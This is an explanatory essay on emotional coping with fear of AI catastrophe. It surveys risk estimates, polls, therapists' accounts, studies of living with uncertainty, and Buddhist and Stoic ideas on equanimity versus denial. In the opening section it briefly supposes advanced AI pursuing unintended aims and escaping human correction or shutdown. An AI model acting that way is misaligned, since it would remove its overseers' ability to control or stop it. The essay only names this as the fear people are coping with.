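# Coping emotionally with the risk of AI catastrophe: acceptance, despair and honest reassurance

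## Who is distressed about AI risk, and what are they facing?

AI anxiety is a loose term for distress about artificial intelligence and its possible effects. Some people worry about their jobs, their privacy or videos they can no longer trust. Others fear that AI will kill everyone. Until recently, mainly specialists held this last fear, but in September and October 2026 American therapists described clients who raised it in sessions, and several polling firms asked the public about it.

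AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. People who fear extinction worry that if such systems pursued aims their makers never intended, humans might be unable to correct them or switch them off. Catastrophe here means that advanced AI kills most or all people, or permanently takes control from them. Many of the same companies and researchers also expect enormous benefits, such as cures for diseases, much faster science and material plenty. Even that prospect unsettles some people. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers tackling large global problems, said that in the best case the world might still change "beyond recognition in the span of a few years", which she also found very scary.

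Informed people disagree enormously about the odds of AI catastrophe. A person's own estimate is half-jokingly called their p(doom), and it means little unless they specify the outcome and time span. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave 0.38%. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median answer for extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who has written about the danger for more than twenty years, regards extinction as the default result of building superhuman AI with present methods.

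Those surveys predate the current generation of systems, and more recent statements have not narrowed the range. In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, put the chance that AI could kill all humans above 10% (Infobae, 2026). CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) includes remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called the probability of something bad very low if companies build AI the right way and very high if they build it the wrong way. Someone looking for the expert view will therefore find figures from below 1% to near certainty, with no agreed method for choosing between them.

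### Fear, anxiety and coping

Psychologists usually separate fear from anxiety by how near the danger is. People fear a threat that is present or close, as a translator might when her employer calls a meeting about the new software. They feel anxiety about something that may or may not come, as she might when she lies awake wondering whether an AI catastrophe will kill her children before they grow up. CBS News used the term "anticipatory anxiety" for this kind of worry about the future.

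The psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman defined coping as a person's changing efforts, in thought and action, to manage demands they judge to tax or exceed their resources. Their book *Stress, Appraisal, and Coping* (1984) set the terms for the field. Drinking to stop thinking about AI is a form of coping under this definition, though a bad one, because efforts count whether or not they work.

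Lazarus and Folkman distinguished two kinds of coping. In problem-focused coping, a person acts on the threat itself, as when a programmer retrains as a safety researcher or a voter calls her senator about regulation. In emotion-focused coping, a person regulates the feeling, for instance by reading AI news once a week instead of every hour. Folkman later added meaning-focused coping, after she studied men who were caring for partners dying of AIDS and who reported good feelings alongside severe distress. In this third kind, a person draws on values or purpose to stay engaged with a situation that may not improve. An example is a researcher who doubts that her project will change the outcome but thinks the work is worth doing anyway.

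A person may end up in acceptance, denial or despair. Acceptance means no longer fighting the fact that a situation, or a feeling about it, exists. Someone who thinks "this may happen, and it frightens me" and then gets on with the day has accepted the risk without approving of it or giving up. Denial means staying calm by disbelieving the evidence, ignoring it or not following through on it. An investor who agrees with every step of the argument that AI is dangerous and then never thinks about it again is still in denial. Despair means no longer treating a desired outcome as worth planning or working for, as when a student leaves university because she has stopped preparing for any future.

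### What the polls measure

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026, found that 52% felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% felt more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Most of the rise among people over 30 came in the first two years, but concern among adults under 30 has kept climbing, from 29% in 2022 to 55% in 2026, the first time a majority of them has given this answer.

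The long rise is far too large to be a sampling accident, but the latest step, from 50% in 2025 to 52%, may be one, since Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for the newer survey alone. The wording is a bigger problem, because Pew asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel and mentioned neither extinction nor loss of control. Someone who is tired of arguing with customer-service chatbots would choose the same option as someone who expects AI to kill them within ten years.

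Most people seem to worry more about ordinary harms than about extinction. In the same Pew survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026) reports a similar figure for fewer job opportunities, 72%, and the same share agreed that AI threatens human connection. When YouGov asked about technology in general, 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, compared with 41% who were concerned that some technology would end the human race.

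Some pollsters have asked people directly about their concern over extinction by AI, and the results depend heavily on the question. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth"; 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. By the end of 2024 the combined share had fallen from 46% to 36%, according to MarketingProfs, and YouGov then recorded a rise during 2025. The later growth has been uneven. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while among conservatives it has barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

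Two polls from September 2026 found higher totals. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Politico commissioned a mid-September survey of 2,064 adults, which Common Dreams reported under the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The 63% combines the 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

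Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled in early summer thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Public warnings by AI insiders between the two polls may explain part of the gap between this figure and the other poll's 73%, but differences in the questions probably explain much of it. A person can be very concerned about a 5% chance of extinction without thinking extinction likely, and "could potentially threaten" is an easy phrase to agree with. People also picture different dangers. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes the same order of concern in a separate survey.

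Saying that one is concerned is also very different from being distressed. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list, which leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and also named AI. Jain's title claims more than these figures support, since a voter may rank rent and health care first and still be frightened at night. Others may answer a pollster's question about extinction without having thought about it before or since, and the ranking does not distinguish them from the voters who are frightened.

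Polls about anxiety have the opposite gap, because they do not measure fear of extinction separately. The American Psychiatric Association's *Annual Mental Health Poll Finds Americans Anxious About Current Events* (2026) shows that anxiety about emerging technology rose over the past year, but current events and paying bills were the most common sources of anxiety, at 62% each. Roughly one in four Americans named AI as a source of anxiety in Thriveworks' *Survey* (2026), which deserves less weight because Thriveworks sells therapy and ran the research itself. To learn how many people the fear of extinction harms, a pollster would have to ask those who expect a catastrophe whether that expectation disrupts their sleep, work or friendships.

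### What therapists hear

Therapists see this distress directly, but only in the people who come to them. Candice Thompson, who practises in Silicon Valley, told The New York Times that fears about AI had become a regular part of her work. She said she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career, a remark also quoted in The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*. Rachel Wood, a therapist who studies the psychological effects of technology, asked psychologists at a workshop in Oregon whether their clients raised existential concerns about AI, and about half said yes. Both accounts come from the same New York Times report, which Asharq Al-Awsat ran in Arabic as *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي*.

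"Existential" has at least two meanings in these reports, the survival of the species and a person's sense of purpose or identity, so Wood's show of hands does not mean that half of therapists are treating people who fear extinction. The clients Wood described often grieved over irreversible change and asked what value they still had to offer. Yuxin Sun, a psychologist in Seattle, traced her clients' existential dread to a loss of control and meaning. Some software engineers told her that AI had taken over the most interesting part of their work. The psychiatrist Tracy Foose, whom Infobae quoted from a Washington Post article, spoke of "existential terror" about discovering that companies could copy her face and voice, not about human extinction.

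Some people do worry about extinction, at times almost constantly. The New York Times report describes a 32-year-old mother of three in New Hampshire who has obsessive-compulsive disorder. She thought about AI almost without a break for several days after she read the latest predictions of doom and learned that people were using image generators to make sexual pictures of others without consent. She compared the worry to a thorn in her shoe that kept pricking while she did other things. She said her mind tricked her into feeling that constant thinking would somehow keep her safe. Her case also shows that fears about AI can be hard to separate, since two quite different harms set off the same bout of worry.

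Most of the clinicians emphasized more immediate worries. Justin Matthews and his wife Jenny, who treat anxiety together, had both seen more clients with anxiety about AI, and he told CBS News that much of it came from uncertainty in the job market. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told The Washington Post that a threat to a job can be so distressing because people who have invested heavily in a career stand to lose a purpose and part of their identity as well as their income. Sha Sajadieh, who leads the AI Index at Stanford University, also thought most distress about AI concerned immediate matters. Sun, however, said that some of her clients were very enthusiastic about AI.

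These accounts show that some people, including some outside the technology industry, bring a fear of catastrophe to therapy, but they don't show how often this happens. Reporters looking for a story about AI anxiety tend to find therapists who have encountered it, and several of these therapists work in places with many technology workers. In a larger American Psychological Association survey, reported in *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, more than three-quarters of psychologists said that patients discuss AI in therapy. That figure doesn't measure fear of catastrophe, because those patients were mostly describing how they use chatbots for support, a diagnosis or companionship.

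### People who work on the risk

The evidence is slightly better for people who work on large-scale risks. Spencer Greenberg, the founder of Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychological tools, ran a survey in 2026 and discussed the results with Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast. His respondents worked on threats to humanity's survival, on animal welfare, or on building the community around effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

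Greenberg gave respondents a list of psychological difficulties and asked which ones they faced in their work. The median respondent chose six. The most common was trouble switching off after work, at 68%, followed by imposter syndrome (the private fear of not being good enough for one's position) at 60%, burnout at 59%, guilt at 56%, and anxiety or worry at 54%. Fewer reported loneliness or isolation (32%) and hopelessness or depression (29%). Just over half (52%) said the difficulties hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

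Very few respondents, however, appeared to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. Rodriguez found this surprising and asked whether the screening questions might have missed something. Greenberg replied that the two diagnoses describe particular patterns, and people can suffer in ways that fit neither. He thought the typical respondent was functioning under chronic strain. Therapists with clients in the field described something similar to Rodriguez. Some people feel excited when they first take the ideas seriously, because they have learned something important and found a cause. Later, many live in a constant state of low-level alarm, compulsively checking the news and feeling unable to slow down.

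The survey is weak evidence. Greenberg's sample was not random, and even in a random sample, a result of 54% would have a margin of error of about ten points either way with 100 respondents and about thirteen with 60. People who struggle may have been keener to answer a survey about struggling, which would raise the figures, but people who had already quit were presumably missing, which would lower them. Respondents chose from a ready-made list, which makes it easy to tick many items. The totals also do not separate people distressed by AI from people distressed by factory farms. Most importantly, there was no control group, so the figures do not show whether these people are worse off than others of their age in demanding jobs.

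That last gap has contributed to a dispute about the cause of the distress. Some people argue that much of it is ordinary, because AI safety work combines long hours, weak boundaries, competition for status and uncertain careers, which would leave people in any field exhausted and doubting themselves. They add that the alternative explanation, that people suffer because they carry the fate of the world, flatters those who give it. Two insiders gave this view some support. Greenberg described an unhealthy contest over who can work the hardest, and Rodriguez admitted that part of her own drive to work more came from wanting others to admire her.

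Academics are the obvious comparison group. In a 2020 *Nature* survey of about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving science because of mental-health concerns related to their work, close to the 45% in Greenberg's survey. Emily Satinsky and colleagues (2021) pooled studies of doctoral students and estimated that 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression and 17% of anxiety. These figures are not directly comparable with Greenberg's 29% and 54%, because Satinsky and colleagues counted people who scored above a threshold on a symptom scale, whereas Greenberg's respondents ticked a word on a list. Greenberg found very few cases of clinical disorder, so people who work on catastrophe might be doing better than doctoral students on that measure, but his sample is too small and too self-selected to say so with confidence.

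The opposing camp argues that academia is a poor baseline because it is notorious for low pay, scarce posts and bad mental health. AI safety has more money, so if its workers are about as anxious and lonely as junior academics, something else must be adding to their distress, probably the subject matter. The other side replies that the money has not made their jobs secure. Many newcomers move between fellowships that last only a few months, usually less than a postdoctoral contract, and then apply again for a grant, an extension or a job. In one dataset of 647 people who had completed fellowships in AI safety or governance, about a fifth had done another such fellowship at some point.

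The ranking of complaints in Greenberg's survey doesn't settle the matter either, because the stakes can also produce ordinary complaints. The top complaints occur in any competitive profession, and fear of death came near the bottom at 22%, though one might expect it to rank first if dread of extinction were the main trouble. But Rodriguez described the thought that every hour spent on board games or on holiday is an hour not spent on reducing the risk of extinction. Someone who believes this will find it hard to rest and will feel guilty for trying, whether their contract is permanent or temporary. The two explanations are therefore less opposed than they look, because the same belief that draws people into the work may both frighten them and lead them to overwork.

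The distinction still matters, because longer contracts and shorter hours would relieve strain caused by working conditions but not strain caused by fear of catastrophe. Researchers could try to separate the two by giving the same symptom scales to AI safety workers and to people in equally insecure and competitive jobs that don't involve catastrophic risk. They could also compare safety workers with one another to see whether distress rises more steeply with a person's p(doom) or as the end of their funding approaches.

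## Why is an uncertain catastrophe so hard to live with?

People suffer from not knowing what will happen as well as from expecting harm, so distress may not rise steadily with a person's p(doom). Someone who gives catastrophe a 90% chance expects far more harm than someone who gives it 10%, but a person who is sure of the worst no longer has to wonder. Psychologists have studied the distress of not knowing in people facing electric shocks, genetic tests, surgery and exam results. None of these studies concerned AI, and some apply to it better than others.

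### Snakes and electric shocks

*Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) reports the most direct experiment. On each of 320 trials, 45 volunteers saw one of two rocks on a screen and guessed whether there was a snake under it. Whenever there was a snake, the volunteer got a painful shock to the left hand. A correct guess earned five pence but did not prevent the shock.

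The experimenters changed the odds every 26 to 38 trials without announcing it. In some stretches one rock hid a snake 90% of the time and the other 10%; in others the split was 70 to 30 or 50 to 50. Volunteers had to keep learning from experience, and they guessed right 68% of the time. They also rated their stress 65 times by moving a marker along a line. The experimenters recorded the pupils of 22 volunteers and the skin conductance of 37, since pupils widen and skin conducts electricity better when the body is aroused. Saliva samples from a smaller group confirmed that the shocks raised cortisol, a stress hormone.

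All three measures of stress peaked when a volunteer believed the chance of a shock was 50%. Statisticians measure the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p by its variance, p(1 − p). The variance is highest at 50% and falls equally on both sides, whereas expected harm keeps rising as the probability increases.

| Chance of a shock | Uncertainty, p(1 − p) | Shocks expected in 100 trials |
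|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 50 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 90 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 99 |

Applied directly to AI, the formula makes some odd predictions. People with a p(doom) of 5% and of 95% should be equally stressed, and both should be less stressed than someone at 50%. Someone who drops from 90% to 50% after reading encouraging research should therefore become more stressed. Moving from 5% to 10% nearly doubles a person's uncertainty, from 0.0475 to 0.09, but moving from 50% to 55% barely changes it.

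People presumably respond to expected harm as well as uncertainty, and the volunteers did report more stress after more shocks. Suppose, for illustration, that stress equals a × p + b × p(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm, a is the weight a person puts on harm, and b is the weight on uncertainty. If a is half of b, stress peaks at a probability of 75%. If a is at least as large as b, stress is highest when the person is sure of doom. Nobody has measured these weights for fear of AI, and a could be very large when the harm is the death of everyone a person loves.

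The experiment is also weaker evidence about high odds than it first appears, because the two rocks always had opposite odds. In a 90/10 stretch, a volunteer faced one dangerous rock and one nearly safe one. If both rocks came up equally often, she could expect about as many shocks as in a 50/50 stretch, but she could see most of them coming and relax when the safe rock appeared. The stress ratings therefore show that unpredictable shocks are worse than a similar number of predictable ones. They don't show that a 90% chance of something terrible is easier to face than a 50% chance, and a person with a p(doom) of 90% doesn't get similar periods of near safety in which to relax.

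There are other reasons to be cautious about applying this result to worry about AI. The volunteers learned each outcome within seconds, over hundreds of trials, and knew they would survive it. Their stress may have helped them, because those whose stress followed uncertainty most closely also guessed best. Someone worried about AI faces a single event that may be years away, with no chance to practise predicting it. De Berker and colleagues do not claim that chronic stress behaves like the brief stress they measured.

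The kind of uncertainty differs too. The randomness that remains even when a person knows the odds predicted the volunteers' stress ratings better than doubt about the odds did. With AI, however, people are largely unsure of the odds themselves, and informed estimates range from below 1% to near certainty.

### Learning the worst

Huntington's disease is in some ways closer to the AI case, because the threat is fatal and often decades away. This inherited disorder gradually destroys control of movement, thought and mood, and has no cure. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it, which is where p(1 − p) peaks. By the early 1990s, clinics could test for genetic markers near the gene, and the results moved most people's estimated risk much closer to 0% or 100%.

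*The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease* (Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues, 1992) followed 135 participants in the Canadian testing programme. The results raised the estimated risk for 37 people and lowered it for 58, while the other 40 had the same risk as before. All of them had counselling and filled in questionnaires on distress, depression and well-being before the test and about a week, six months and a year after the results.

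People with good news felt less distress at every follow-up. Those with bad news showed no significant change from their starting point at any follow-up, though their distress and depression fell slightly over the year. The people whose risk had not changed reported lower well-being than before at every follow-up. After a year, they were also more depressed and had lower well-being than the people who had learned they would probably develop the disease.

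That last result is striking but fragile, because the differences at twelve months only just reached statistical significance and the groups were small. Having no answer because the test failed is also a different experience from deciding not to hear the result. Everyone in the programme had come forward for testing, so they may have found not knowing especially hard. Others at risk prefer not to know. The at-risk respondents in a Slovak survey, *Psychosocial Impact of Huntington’s Disease and Incentives to Improve Care*, were determined not to take the test, partly because they feared knowledge they could never undo.

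According to *Psychological interventions for individuals affected by Huntington's disease*, people at risk suffer both from uncertainty about their genes and from anticipation of the illness, and a positive test ends only the uncertainty. No test can end the uncertainty about AI. Someone who raises their p(doom) from 50% to 99% to feel calmer has become more certain without any new evidence.

### Permanent and reversible losses

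Waiting can also be hard when the news is likely to be good. *Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) studied patients who had just had a colostomy or a similar operation, in which surgeons bring the bowel out through the abdomen so that waste collects in a bag. The operation was reversible for 41 patients and permanent for 30. The patients answered questionnaires one week, one month and six months after leaving hospital.

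Over the six months, the permanent group's life satisfaction rose from 4.06 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale, while the reversible group's fell from 4.44 to 3.95. Patients also rated their lives from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best). On that scale, the permanent group rose from 5.57 to 6.89 and the reversible group fell from 5.80 to 5.29. The reversible group's declines were small enough to be due to chance, so the safer reading is that the permanent patients adapted and the reversible patients did not.

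Smith and colleagues suggested several explanations. Admitting a loss hurts, so a patient who expects a second operation may put off admitting his. He may also see no point in getting used to a bag he will soon be rid of, and he can compare every bad day with the better future he expects.

The study was not randomised, although anatomy mostly decides who can have a reversal. Cancer was more common in the permanent group and bowel disease in the reversible one, and the researchers adjusted for this and for how much trouble the bag caused. More seriously, 13 patients had already had their reversal by the six-month survey, and the researchers excluded their post-reversal scores. The reversible group at six months therefore included only people still waiting, some perhaps because of medical setbacks. Only 33 patients gave usable answers at both the start and the end.

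Permanence doesn't guarantee adaptation either. Peeters, Smith and colleagues found in two studies that people with new disabilities expected their well-being to improve significantly but later reported little improvement.

### Waiting for results

Kate Sweeny, a psychologist at the University of California, Riverside, has studied law graduates during the four-month wait for their California bar exam results. She and Sara Andrews surveyed 50 of them before the exam, four times during the wait and once after the results (Medical Xpress, *Waiting for uncertain news is easier for some people than for others*, 2014). Anxiety and rumination (repeatedly going over the same thoughts) were highest just after the exam and again as the results drew near. Howell and Sweeny (2016), in *Is waiting bad for subjective health?*, found a similar pattern in graduates' sleep and self-rated health, which were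 worst at the beginning and end of the wait.

*Two definitions of waiting well* (2016), a larger study of 230 graduates, tested whether their coping strategies made the wait easier. The strategies mostly did not help, and some seemed to backfire. But graduates who had been anxious and pessimistic during the wait responded more productively to failure and more joyfully to success than those who had suffered little. Sweeny said that the worriers had made contingency plans, while bad news left the calm graduates "shattered and paralyzed", according to ABA Journal's *Worrying has its benefits, study of law grads finds*.

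The finding does not prove that worry prepares people. Some pessimists may have been less surprised by failure because they knew they had done badly. Still, the finding is a reason not to judge a way of waiting only by how pleasant it is.

*Is Waiting the Hardest Part?* (Sweeny and Falkenstein, 2015) complicates the conclusion people sometimes draw from such work, that waiting is worse than bad news. It found that anxiety was higher before bad news, at least just before people heard it, but that anger, disappointment, depression and regret were stronger afterwards.

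Law graduates know when their wait will end, but people worried about AI have no such date. A new model, a researcher's public resignation or a revised forecast can each feel like getting a result, yet the uncertainty remains. Brain tumour patients who have regular scans face similar uncertainty. Most of those interviewed for *The experience of interval scans for adults* found waiting for results the most difficult time. Some pushed the thought away, and others looked for clues. One man reasoned that the hospital would have rung sooner with bad news. People who search AI researchers' social media posts for hints about unreleased models may be doing much the same.

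### Intolerance of uncertainty

Some people bear uncertainty much better than others. In Sweeny's study of 50 graduates, being comfortable with uncertainty and optimistic about the future mattered far more during the wait than self-esteem did. Clinical psychologists use the term "intolerance of uncertainty" for a tendency to find not knowing unbearable whatever the odds. Canadian researchers studying chronic worriers developed a questionnaire for it in the 1990s, in which respondents rate how well statements such as "uncertainty makes life intolerable" describe them. Someone with this tendency may lie awake over a p(doom) of 10% because it isn't zero, while another person with the same estimate sleeps well.

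De Berker and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 43 of their volunteers and found that people with higher scores tended to have smaller pupils, although one might have expected larger ones. So the trait is not simply a stronger bodily reaction. It may show more clearly in what people do to escape the feeling.

People may respond to the uncertainty by checking the news or asking for reassurance. Suppose a woman reads that a well-known scientist expects AI to kill everyone within ten years. She asks her husband if it's true. He says most experts put the odds much lower, and within minutes she feels better. But his answer doesn't rule out a catastrophe, so by evening she has found a gap in it, perhaps that he hasn't read the scientist's argument. She asks him again, asks a chatbot, or looks for an expert who disagrees with the scientist.

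The relief keeps the cycle going. Psychologists call it negative reinforcement when people repeat an action because it removes something unpleasant. Each time the woman asks and feels better, she learns to ask sooner, and she never finds out that the fear would have faded if she hadn't asked. She may also come to treat every doubt as an emergency, because she has always responded that way. The mother in New Hampshire who felt that constant thinking would somehow keep her safe had learned something similar.

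Clinicians know this cycle mainly from obsessive-compulsive disorder and health anxiety, so applying it to fear of AI is a plausible extrapolation. A frightened patient can sometimes get a clear test result. Someone frightened of AI can't get one, and the next expert she consults may put the chance of catastrophe at 90%. Asking questions isn't wrong in itself. A student who asks about AI timelines once, to decide whether to start a six-year degree, can stop when she knows enough to choose. Someone seeking reassurance already knows the answer and asks again for relief. Several treatments for worry teach people to leave such questions open.

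Comfort that nobody asked for can also make people feel dismissed. Seriously ill patients interviewed for *Breaking the patientification process* often heard "don't worry" from staff and relatives, and some felt that others saw their reasonable fear as hypochondria.

A person can also end the waiting by deciding that they already know the answer. One man concludes that AI is all hype, another that everyone will be dead by 2035, and both can stop following the news. By the formula, moving from 50% to either 1% or 99% cuts uncertainty from 0.25 to about 0.01, so both conclusions bring the same relief, although only one is frightening. That relief isn't evidence for either view, and it may not last, since the man who thinks AI is all hype has to explain away each more capable model.

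### Does hope delay adaptation?

Peter Ubel, one of the researchers on the colostomy study, told Time that "hope has a dark side" because it can make people put off getting on with their lives. This reasoning seems to imply, uncomfortably, that someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely would do better to treat it as settled and start adapting now.

The patients in these studies, however, could do little to change what they were waiting for. Nobody with the Huntington's gene could prevent the disease, and no colostomy patient could reconnect his own bowel, so they lost almost nothing by adapting. Whether an AI catastrophe happens depends partly on laws, research and company decisions that people can still influence. A voter who has accepted extinction has less reason to call her senator. One call matters little, but if most worried people adapt this way, catastrophe becomes more likely.

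In medicine, too, a positive gene test can sometimes lead people to accept cancer as their fate, give up on prevention and skip follow-up mammograms that might still save them, as the researcher Codori explained in CancerNetwork's *How People Respond to Gene Testing for Adult Onset Disorders*. Codori also followed 24 people who had inconclusive tests for an inherited form of colon cancer and whose doctors had urged them to have a colonoscopy. Those who had one had felt less stress over the testing than those who didn't. This is weak evidence, from a small group, against the idea that people must be afraid in order to act.

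The colostomy patients also adapted to something they lived with every day, whereas extinction would leave no one alive to adapt. A person who adapts to it in advance is adapting to a forecast, and if the forecast is wrong, they may have given up a career or a friendship for nothing.

The uncertainty could last for decades and may well be permanent. A person could try to adapt by accepting that no answer is coming soon, while still working to prevent the catastrophe. Some of the brain tumour patients seem to have tried something similar, accepting that they could not control the results and avoiding both high hopes and great anxiety. But nobody has shown that people adapt to open-ended uncertainty about AI the way some patients adapted to a permanent colostomy. The Huntington's study gives some reason for doubt, since people whose risk had not changed reported lower well-being a year after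 the test than before it.

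## What is the difference between equanimity and denial?

A person who feels calm about AI may have faced the danger or may have stopped looking at it. Other people often can't tell which, and the person may not know either. Rodriguez (2026) described a common suspicion that feeling calm when the world is on fire may just mean that someone hasn't taken the situation in. If that were right, anyone who wanted to be honest about AI would have to stay frightened.

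Equanimity is steadiness of mind in someone who is fully aware of a threat and still cares about it. Someone in denial gets a similar calm by not facing the threat or how much it matters. Religious and philosophical teachers worried about this resemblance long before psychologists tried to measure it.

### Buddhist equanimity and its near enemy

The Buddhist word for equanimity is *upekkhā*. Buddhaghosa's *Visuddhimagga*, a meditation manual from around the fifth century, teaches it as the last of four attitudes towards other beings. A meditator must first develop loving-kindness, compassion and gladness at other people's success. Buddhaghosa compared the practitioner to a mother with four sons. She wants the small child to grow up, the sick one to recover and the youth to enjoy his youth, and she doesn't worry about the one who is busy with his own affairs, though she still loves him.

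Buddhaghosa gave each attitude a "far enemy", which is its opposite, and a "near enemy", which resembles it and so can easily take its place. The far enemies of equanimity are greed and resentment, because nobody can look on evenly while feeling either. Its near enemy is the "equanimity of unknowing", the calm of an ordinary person who is "unperceiving of danger". A person with equanimity sees the danger and stays calm. Buddhaghosa also wrote that compassion fails when it produces sorrow, so he would not have accepted distress as proof that someone cares.

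The modern meditation teacher Donald Rothberg adds denial, resignation and complacency to the list of near enemies. In *Equanimity and Denial*, Guhyapati applied the idea to environmental collapse, criticizing people who say smugly that the planet will survive and only humanity will die, and who mistake this for wisdom. Some people say much the same about AI. A philosopher might defend that view after thinking hard about what would be lost, but Guhyapati was criticizing people who use it to avoid feeling anything. He didn't judge them harshly, because he thought denial protects people from being overwhelmed and that they can give it up only gradually.

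Seeing the danger isn't always enough. In *Relating Equanimity to Mindfulness*, Anālayo (2021) retold a story in which one monk repeatedly contradicted the senior monk Sāriputta in public. The Buddha's attendant, Ānanda, knew what was happening but did nothing, and the Buddha rebuked him for watching with equanimity when the situation called for compassion. In Access to Insight's *The Four Sublime States*, the monk Nyanaponika wrote that compassion must keep sending equanimity back into "the battle of the world", or equanimity will turn into cold indifference.

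The distinction between equanimity and denial is easier to adopt than the Buddhist reasons for calm. Buddhaghosa said that equanimity arises from seeing that beings own their deeds and that their happiness depends on their own choices. This is the doctrine of karma, and it offers little to someone who doesn't believe that a child killed in an AI catastrophe would be experiencing the results of past actions. That person can still ask whether their calm comes from seeing the danger or from overlooking it.

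### What is up to us

In *The Handbook*, Epictetus, a Stoic philosopher of the first and second centuries, offered a different route to calm. He separated things within our power, such as opinions, aims and desires, from things beyond it, such as our bodies, property and reputation. *What Is and Is Not in Our Control*, from Dickinson College Commentaries, explains that people who confuse the two end up frustrated. A researcher who feels personally responsible for humanity's survival has made this mistake. But Epictetus also told his students to be ready to say that anything beyond their power is "nothing to you". Humanity's survival is beyond any one person's power, so this sounds like advice not to care about it.

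Epictetus, in *How magnanimity is consistent with care*, compared life to a game of dice. A player can't choose how the dice fall, but he can play the throw carefully. Ball players don't think the ball itself is good or bad, but they care about throwing and catching it well, and they play worse if they are afraid. Epictetus said that Socrates played this way at his trial, though the "ball" was his life, his freedom and his children's future. A safety engineer could think about her work the same way. She can't control what rival companies build, but she can test her own company's model carefully, and terror would make her worse at it.

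She would not have to accept everything else Epictetus believed. He held that outcomes are neither good nor bad in themselves, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epictetus (55–135 C.E.)*, he thought a divine intelligence makes the world the best it can be. Someone who thinks extinction would be terrible can't agree with the first claim and may well reject the second. She can still put her effort into what she does while caring very much about the outcome.

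The harder problem is deciding where one's power ends. Epictetus described a passenger who chooses the captain, the crew and the day of sailing. When a storm comes, the passenger says that he has done his part and the rest is the captain's business. But perhaps he could have helped bail out the water. A voter who says that AI is out of her hands may be right, or she may be understating her influence because it is convenient. The Stoic division between what is and isn't in our power helps more against panic than against denial, because a person can avoid a duty by deciding that it is beyond her power.

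### Measuring equanimity

Desbordes and colleagues (2015), in *Moving Beyond Mindfulness*, defined equanimity as an even-minded state or tendency towards all experiences, whether pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. They proposed measuring it as an outcome in studies of meditation, because "mindfulness" mixes several things together. According to Anālayo, they thought its main sign was a "faster return to baseline" after an emotional response. On this view, an equanimous person's stomach may still drop when she reads an alarming report, but she is steady again a few minutes later.

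Recovery speed alone can't distinguish equanimity from denial, since someone could also recover quickly by deciding that the report is nonsense. Questionnaires have a similar weakness. In *Reliability and validity of an equanimity questionnaire*, Juneau, Pellerin and colleagues (2020) gave a new scale to 265 adults. Its two parts cover an even-minded state of mind and "hedonic independence", which roughly means not being ruled by what feels pleasant or unpleasant. A person in denial could sincerely report being even-minded.

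Daniel Weinberger, Gary Schwartz and Richard Davidson showed in 1979 how misleading people's reports of their own calm can be. They gave 40 male students the stressful task of completing phrases, some of them sexual or aggressive. One group, whom the researchers called repressors, had said on questionnaires that they were rarely anxious but had also answered defensively. They showed stronger reactions in heart rate, sweating and muscle tension than students who were low in anxiety and not defensive. The sample was small and entirely male, but the result is a good reason not to take a claim of calm at face value.

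### Acceptance and avoidance

Clinical psychologists usually contrast acceptance with experiential avoidance, a term Steven Hayes and colleagues set out in 1996. It means trying to escape unwanted thoughts, feelings or memories even though doing so causes harm. The contrast concerns feelings more than facts. Someone who agrees that AI is dangerous but drinks every evening to keep from feeling afraid is avoiding the fear without denying the evidence.

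In 2006, Laura Campbell-Sills and colleagues compared the two approaches by showing a distressing film to 60 people with anxiety or mood disorders. They told some to suppress their emotions and others to accept them. Both groups felt about equally bad during the film, but those who accepted their emotions felt less distress afterwards. Their heart rates also fell during the film, while heart rates in the suppression group rose. Acceptance seemed to help people recover, which fits the sign that Desbordes and colleagues proposed. But the film lasted only a few minutes, and researchers have had to test acceptance-based therapy separately on longer-lasting problems.

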